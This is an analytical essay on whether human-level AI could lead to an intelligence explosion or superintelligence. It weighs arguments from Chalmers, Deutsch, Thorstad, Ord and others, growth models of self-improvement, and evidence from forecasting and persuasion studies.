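There is little reason to think human intelligence is the maximum possible. A human brain has to fit through a birth canal and run on about twenty watts, and its signals travel at roughly a hundred metres a second at best, less than a millionth of the speed of signals in a wire. Engineers building a machine would not have to work within these limits. Chalmers also builds on McDermott's remark that it would be surprising if the minimum intelligence needed for civilisation were also the maximum possible. Our species built cities within a few hundred thousand years of appearing,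 which is very quick by evolutionary standards. This suggests that our intelligence is closer to that minimum than to the maximum.

We might still be on a local peak, where every small change to a mind like ours makes it worse even though much better minds are possible. Chalmers thinks this is unlikely because minds can differ in an enormous number of ways, and we are on a peak only if no small change in any of them would help. Designers can also skip the intermediate steps. For example, they built cars without starting from horses, which no series of small improvements could have turned into cars.

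The other claim, that our power to create intelligence stops at our own level, seems to require a coincidence. Machines often learn from human examples and might stall at the level of those examples, which could explain the coincidence. But according to Brockman's transcript, Chalmers pointed out in 2019 that programs in the AlphaZero family had taught themselves Go from scratch and become better at it than people. They could do this because the rules of Go determine who has won. A program can also check a mathematical proof, but there is no equally clear test of whether advice was wise. Machines might therefore go far beyond us in mathematics while staying closer to our level in wisdom.

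### Faster, more numerous or better

A machine that thought exactly as we do could still outdo us by thinking faster, or by working with thousands of copies of itself. A machine could also think *better*, by having ideas that people would not reach with the same time and number of helpers. Speed and numbers cannot make up for a mind that is too limited. A million mice, for example, each thinking a million times faster than usual, would not discover that the Earth goes round the Sun.

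Human minds are a more promising starting point. Chalmers imagines a being that could achieve in one second as much as the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, achieved with hundreds of geniuses over five years. The number of seconds in five years is

5 × 365.25 × 24 × 60 × 60 ≈ 158 million

One way to build a superintelligence would be to emulate hundreds of geniuses, run each emulation about 160 million times as fast as a brain, and let them work together. They would live through about twenty years in the time it took you to speak a four-second sentence.

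None of these minds would be cleverer than the original geniuses. Chalmers still thinks the group would be many levels beyond us, at least as far as we are beyond a dog and perhaps as far as we are beyond a mouse. He offers the example in reply to McDermott, who doubted that superintelligence was possible but allowed that there might be hundreds of AI+ systems.

The example leaves out much of the Manhattan Project's work, such as building reactors and huge factories to separate uranium. Thinking faster would not have made the concrete set any sooner. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) makes this point more generally in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, following the economist Philippe Aghion and his colleagues. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process as much as they like but can't speed up the rest, the whole process will never go more than ten times as fast. Suppose that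 six months of the project's five years were unavoidable waiting. The emulated geniuses would then still need six months to build a bomb, even if they did all their thinking in a second. They would have a much bigger advantage in mathematics, which involves little waiting.

It is unclear whether the group would count as superintelligent, though the answer wouldn't affect how hard the group would be to compete with. Chalmers stipulates that speed alone adds nothing to intelligence, but he also calls this case something quite close to an intelligence explosion. In the symposium on Chalmers's paper, Hutter argued that becoming faster is hard to distinguish from becoming more intelligent. Chalmers agrees that the distinction isn't easy to draw. He suggests separating improvements in speed from improvements in algorithms, then stipulating which of them count as gains in intelligence.

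### Could there be ideas that only machines understand?

Deutsch thinks machines could exceed us only in speed and memory. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in the interview *David Deutsch* that people and AGIs have the same range, meaning that anything one can understand, the other can too.

Part of Deutsch's argument is that a brain can run any program that a computer can, apart from limits of speed and memory, which we could overcome by adding hardware. If somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, we can use the same technology to speed up our own thinking. He argues that even if certain ideas or feelings needed a special kind of hardware, we could install an artificial version in anybody who lacked it, because a special part of the brain affects the rest only by sending signals and altering chemicals, and an artificial part could work out which signals to send.

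The astrophysicist Martin Rees suggested that some aspects of reality may be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* reproduces Deutsch's reply from his book *The Beginning of Infinity*. Deutsch argues that if the obstacle is speed or memory, computers can help us, as pencil and paper always have. If it is anything else, he says, Rees is claiming that part of the world cannot be explained, which amounts to an appeal to the supernatural. Deutsch therefore considers people *universal explainers*, able to explain anything that anyone could explain. He guesses that every true AI would be one too, and would be a person.

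If Deutsch is right, the comparison with a mouse is misleading, because we can explain things and a mouse cannot. Expecting machines to surpass us as far as we surpass mice assumes that another jump of that size remains to be made, and the comparison gives no reason to believe that. History gives Deutsch some support. Human brains have changed little in tens of thousands of years, but in that time people have gone from stone tools to quantum theory. Mice have made no comparable progress by learning from one another. Deutsch thinks the difference between an ape's intellect and ours lies mainly in the program, and he told Patel that an ape could have a fully human intellect if someone made the right intricate changes to its neurons.

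But Deutsch's reply to Rees overlooks the possibility that an explanation exists but is too big for us to understand. One reader quoted in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* objects that our memories are finite, and that a large enough difference in quantity amounts to a difference in kind. Suppose the shortest explanation of something ran to ten million pages, and nobody could see why it worked without holding most of it in mind at once. It would not be supernatural. Another reader suggests that a person with a computer could check every line and still not understand it, because the understanding would belong to the whole system and not to the person.

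Deutsch can answer that we could build the extra memory into our brains. That may be true, but Chalmers defines the human level by present human standards, and he counts people with computing hardware in their brains as artificial. By his definitions, a physicist who needed such an implant to follow the explanation would count as AI+.

Patel doubts that even people all have the same range. He cites a survey in which 21–24% of Americans were at the lowest level of literacy, unable to do things like add up a bank deposit slip, and asks whether they could explain quantum computing. Deutsch says they could in principle, unless they have brain damage. He thinks they lack knowledge and the wish to acquire it, and compares them to a friend who will never learn Mandarin because he will never want to enough. Patel replies that identical twins who grow up in different families get very similar IQ scores,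 which suggests that hardware matters. Deutsch suggests that an influence nobody has measured, such as how adults treat the twins when they are small, could explain this.

Patel's evidence doesn't refute Deutsch, because even if Patel is right about the twins, slow learners might eventually understand everything that fast learners do. But it does show that we can predict little about what people will achieve from what they could understand "in principle".

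Deutsch's view also allows for superintelligence in the capability sense. A machine might have only the kinds of ideas people can have, but have them 160 million times as fast and never forget one. Such a machine could easily be much better than the best human brains in nearly every field, which is all Bostrom's definition requires.

### Do more intelligent systems design better ones?

Chalmers argues from AI+ to superintelligence using Good's idea that a machine better than us at designing machines could design one better than itself. For this to continue, the gains from one machine to the next must not dwindle away. He therefore proposes a *proportionality thesis*, that any gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Roughly, if one designer is 10% more intelligent than another, it can design a system at least 10% more intelligent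 than the other could.

As evidence, Chalmers compares Turing with an average person. He thinks their design abilities differed relatively little, but Turing designed a computer and the average person would have designed nothing of importance.

Thorstad points out that this is one example from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. It can't show that gains stay large after many rounds of improvement. He also thinks the example confuses intelligence with the ability to design intelligent systems. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, but they could not have designed what he did. Talking only about design ability would avoid the confusion, but the example would then have to show that Turing's machines were good designers, and it is not obvious that they could design anything.

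These criticisms of the example are convincing, but the thesis might still be true. Chalmers needs it to hold for only one type of system, and only for enough generations to reach superintelligence. He later wrote that the success of his arguments may depend largely on this thesis, and that he was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 articles in the symposium had focused on it.

Being able to improve the next generation is not enough for an intelligence explosion. Chalmers reports a parody of Good's argument, suggested by a teacher in the audience at Berkeley, that shows this. A superteacher is someone we teach to be better at teaching than any existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, who could do the same, and there would be a "teaching explosion". Nobody expects this to happen. A teacher who is 10% better than another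 doesn't necessarily produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and the pupils' brains limit what they can learn. AI designers, unlike teachers, can give their pupils bigger brains.

### Gains that shrink

Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this sort. Suppose that the first machine to surpass us is 10% more intelligent than we are, and that it designs one only 5% better than itself, which designs one 2.5% better, and so on. After any number of generations, intelligence relative to ours will be less than

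1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × … ≈ 1.21

So the machines would never be more than about 21% more intelligent than we are, even if they went on improving forever. But returns can diminish in other ways, and the results are very different:

| Gains in successive generations | Intelligence relative to ours |
|---|---|
| 10%, 10%, 10%, … | No limit: over 100 times ours by the 49th generation |
| 10%, 9.5%, 9.03%, … (each gain is 5% smaller than the last) | Never more than about 7 times ours |
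| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, … (each gain is half the last) | Never more than about 1.21 times ours |
| 10%, 5%, 3.33%, 2.5%, … (10% divided by the number of the generation) | No limit, but it takes about 620 generations to double |

Diminishing returns therefore don't always produce a ceiling, and a ceiling need not be low. To tell whether there is one, and how high it is, we would have to know how quickly the gains shrink.

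McDermott objects that a series of increases reaches a limit if each is exponentially smaller than the one before. Chalmers answers that his argument rules this out by definition, because each system in his series must exceed the previous one by at least a fixed amount. The definition doesn't guarantee that anyone could build the next system, and Chalmers accepts that an opponent can still question whether that is possible.

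McDermott also objected that nobody can extend a method without limit. Chalmers replies that he needs only a small extension, from human-level AI to AI+. He expects that more intelligent systems will then come up with new methods, much as engineers moved on to jets after getting most of what they could out of propellers.

In a more technical version of the objection, McDermott argued that if no fast method solves every NP-hard problem, as is commonly believed, there are no extendible methods. Muehlhauser (2012) replies that McDermott's definition of an extendible method is too strict because it requires each improved program to solve quickly every problem of a certain size in a very hard class. For an intelligence explosion, a program only has to improve itself until it vastly outperforms people, who can't solve all those problems quickly either.

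Human evolution may offer a clue about the returns on improving a mind. *New report: Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, which summarises a longer paper on the question, suggests that our ancestors' brains kept growing because each addition was becoming more worthwhile, presumably as the wiring improved. Brains use a lot of energy, so a larger one had to bring some benefit, but that benefit was more surviving children. If our ancestors gained mainly by outwitting one another, we can learn little from this evidence about designing minds.

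### Fishing for ideas

Thorstad makes the most detailed case against an intelligence explosion. He grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence. He says his arguments show only that nobody has given good enough reasons to expect an explosion, not that one is physically impossible. He rejects claims of extreme growth. In one model he attributes to Bostrom, intelligence takes 7.5 months to double, is a thousand times greater after 17.9 months, and approaches infinity at 18 months. Thorstad compares this with a 1960 model which predicted that the world's population, now a little over eight billion, would become infinite by 2026.

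Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the first fish are easy to catch but those that remain are deeper and more cunning. In the 1950s, drug companies got more than forty new drugs approved in the United States for every billion dollars they spent on research, after adjusting for inflation. By the 2000s they got less than one. In computing, research on semiconductors became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad argues that artificial researchers would have the same trouble, because the problem itself makes good ideas scarce, whoever works on it. They would also run into physical limits, since the smallest transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.

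The semiconductor example can also support the other side. Although research became much less productive, the industry kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years by spending far more on research. Over 43 years, that multiplied the number by roughly three million. A program can be copied in seconds, while a human researcher takes decades to raise and educate. If better AI meant many more artificial researchers, their numbers might make up for the scarcity of ideas. Thorstad can reply that copies need chips and electricity, and that the industry's rising costs are unsustainable. Neither side has settled the empirical question of how these forces would balance.

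Thorstad also cites evidence that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance, for example in chess ratings. Whether the chess gains are linear depends on the scale. On the usual rating scale, each extra 400 points multiplies the ratio of a player's expected score to a given opponent's by ten, so a program whose rating rises linearly is improving exponentially by that measure. His weather forecasting comparison doesn't have this problem, and he is right that anyone who predicts exponential growth in intelligence should say what they are measuring.

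### Getting there slowly

If Thorstad is right, there will be no intelligence explosion, but machines could still become superintelligent. He calculates that if intelligence grew by 2% a year, it would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. That is too slow to be an explosion, but the resulting machines would be far more intelligent than humans.

The philosopher Toby Ord describes a standard way to model the possibilities. The rate at which a system's intelligence grows depends on how intelligent it already is, raised to some power *p*:

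rate of growth = c × I<sup>p</sup>

Here I is intelligence and c is a constant. A higher *p* means that extra intelligence does more to speed up further progress. Suppose that the first doubling takes a year. The time needed to reach a hundred times the starting level is then:

| *p* | Type of growth | Time to grow a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | Slower than linear | About 3,300 years |
| 0 | Linear | 99 years |
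| ½ | Quadratic | About 22 years |
| 1 | Exponential | About 6.6 years |
| 2 | Hyperbolic, heading for infinity at two years | Just under 2 years |

In this model, intelligence eventually passes every finite level, whatever the value of *p*. The value affects only how long this takes, so an argument that *p* is low is only a reason to expect slower progress. Real machines would meet physical limits somewhere, and we can't tell from the model whether those limits are near the human level or far above it.

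Even hyperbolic growth would have to slow down. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described a "speed explosion" in 1985. In a later version that Chalmers quotes, AI designers double the speed of computers after two years. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next takes six months, and so on. The total is

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

so speed would become infinite after four years. Chalmers says that the laws of physics rule this out, though they may allow speeds far beyond ours. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* explains one way the process would probably end. Each round of improvement takes some physical time, for instance to make the new chips. Once nobody can shorten that time any further, growth stops accelerating in this way. If each generation still brought a 10% gain, ordinary exponential growth would follow.

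### Tasks with a ceiling

At some tasks, nobody can do much better than a competent person. For example, someone who plays noughts and crosses correctly will never lose, even to a superintelligence. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that more important tasks may be like this. They predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. In their view, some events are so unpredictable that the best human forecasters are already close to the limit of possible accuracy.

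A common way to score forecasts shows how such a limit works. The Brier score is the square of the difference between the probability someone gave and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose that a candidate has a 70% chance of winning, given everything that anyone could find out. A perfect forecaster says 70% and can expect a score of

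0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21

Someone who says 60% can expect a score of 0.22, so even a perfect forecaster would do only slightly better. But the limit depends on what forecasters can find out. Tomorrow's weather once looked almost as unpredictable as an election does now, and satellites and computers made it much easier to predict. A machine that read every local newspaper in the country might have good reason to raise the 70% to 90%.

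The Forecasting Research Institute's ongoing test, ForecastBench, asks about future events, so no system can have memorised the answers. In October 2025 the institute reported average scores, adjusted for the difficulty of the questions, of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best AI system. Lower is better, and always answering 50% would score 0.25. The institute projected that AI would catch up in late 2026 if the trend continued. Those results fitted Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction at the time, but newer systems are much more capable. Even matching superforecasters would not refute the prediction, because AI would have to do meaningfully better than people. The test also covers many subjects besides geopolitics, and it doesn't compare AI with teams of trained people using their own software.

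The evidence on persuasion is less favourable to them. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as experienced professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. This suggests that skilled people can be well below the ceiling at persuasion.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, however, was only about persuading people to act against their own interests. Donating costs money, but people who give to a cause they have come to care about are not clearly acting against their interests. To test the prediction properly, researchers would have to see whether AI is better than a skilled con artist at getting people to do things that really harm them, which would be hard to do ethically.
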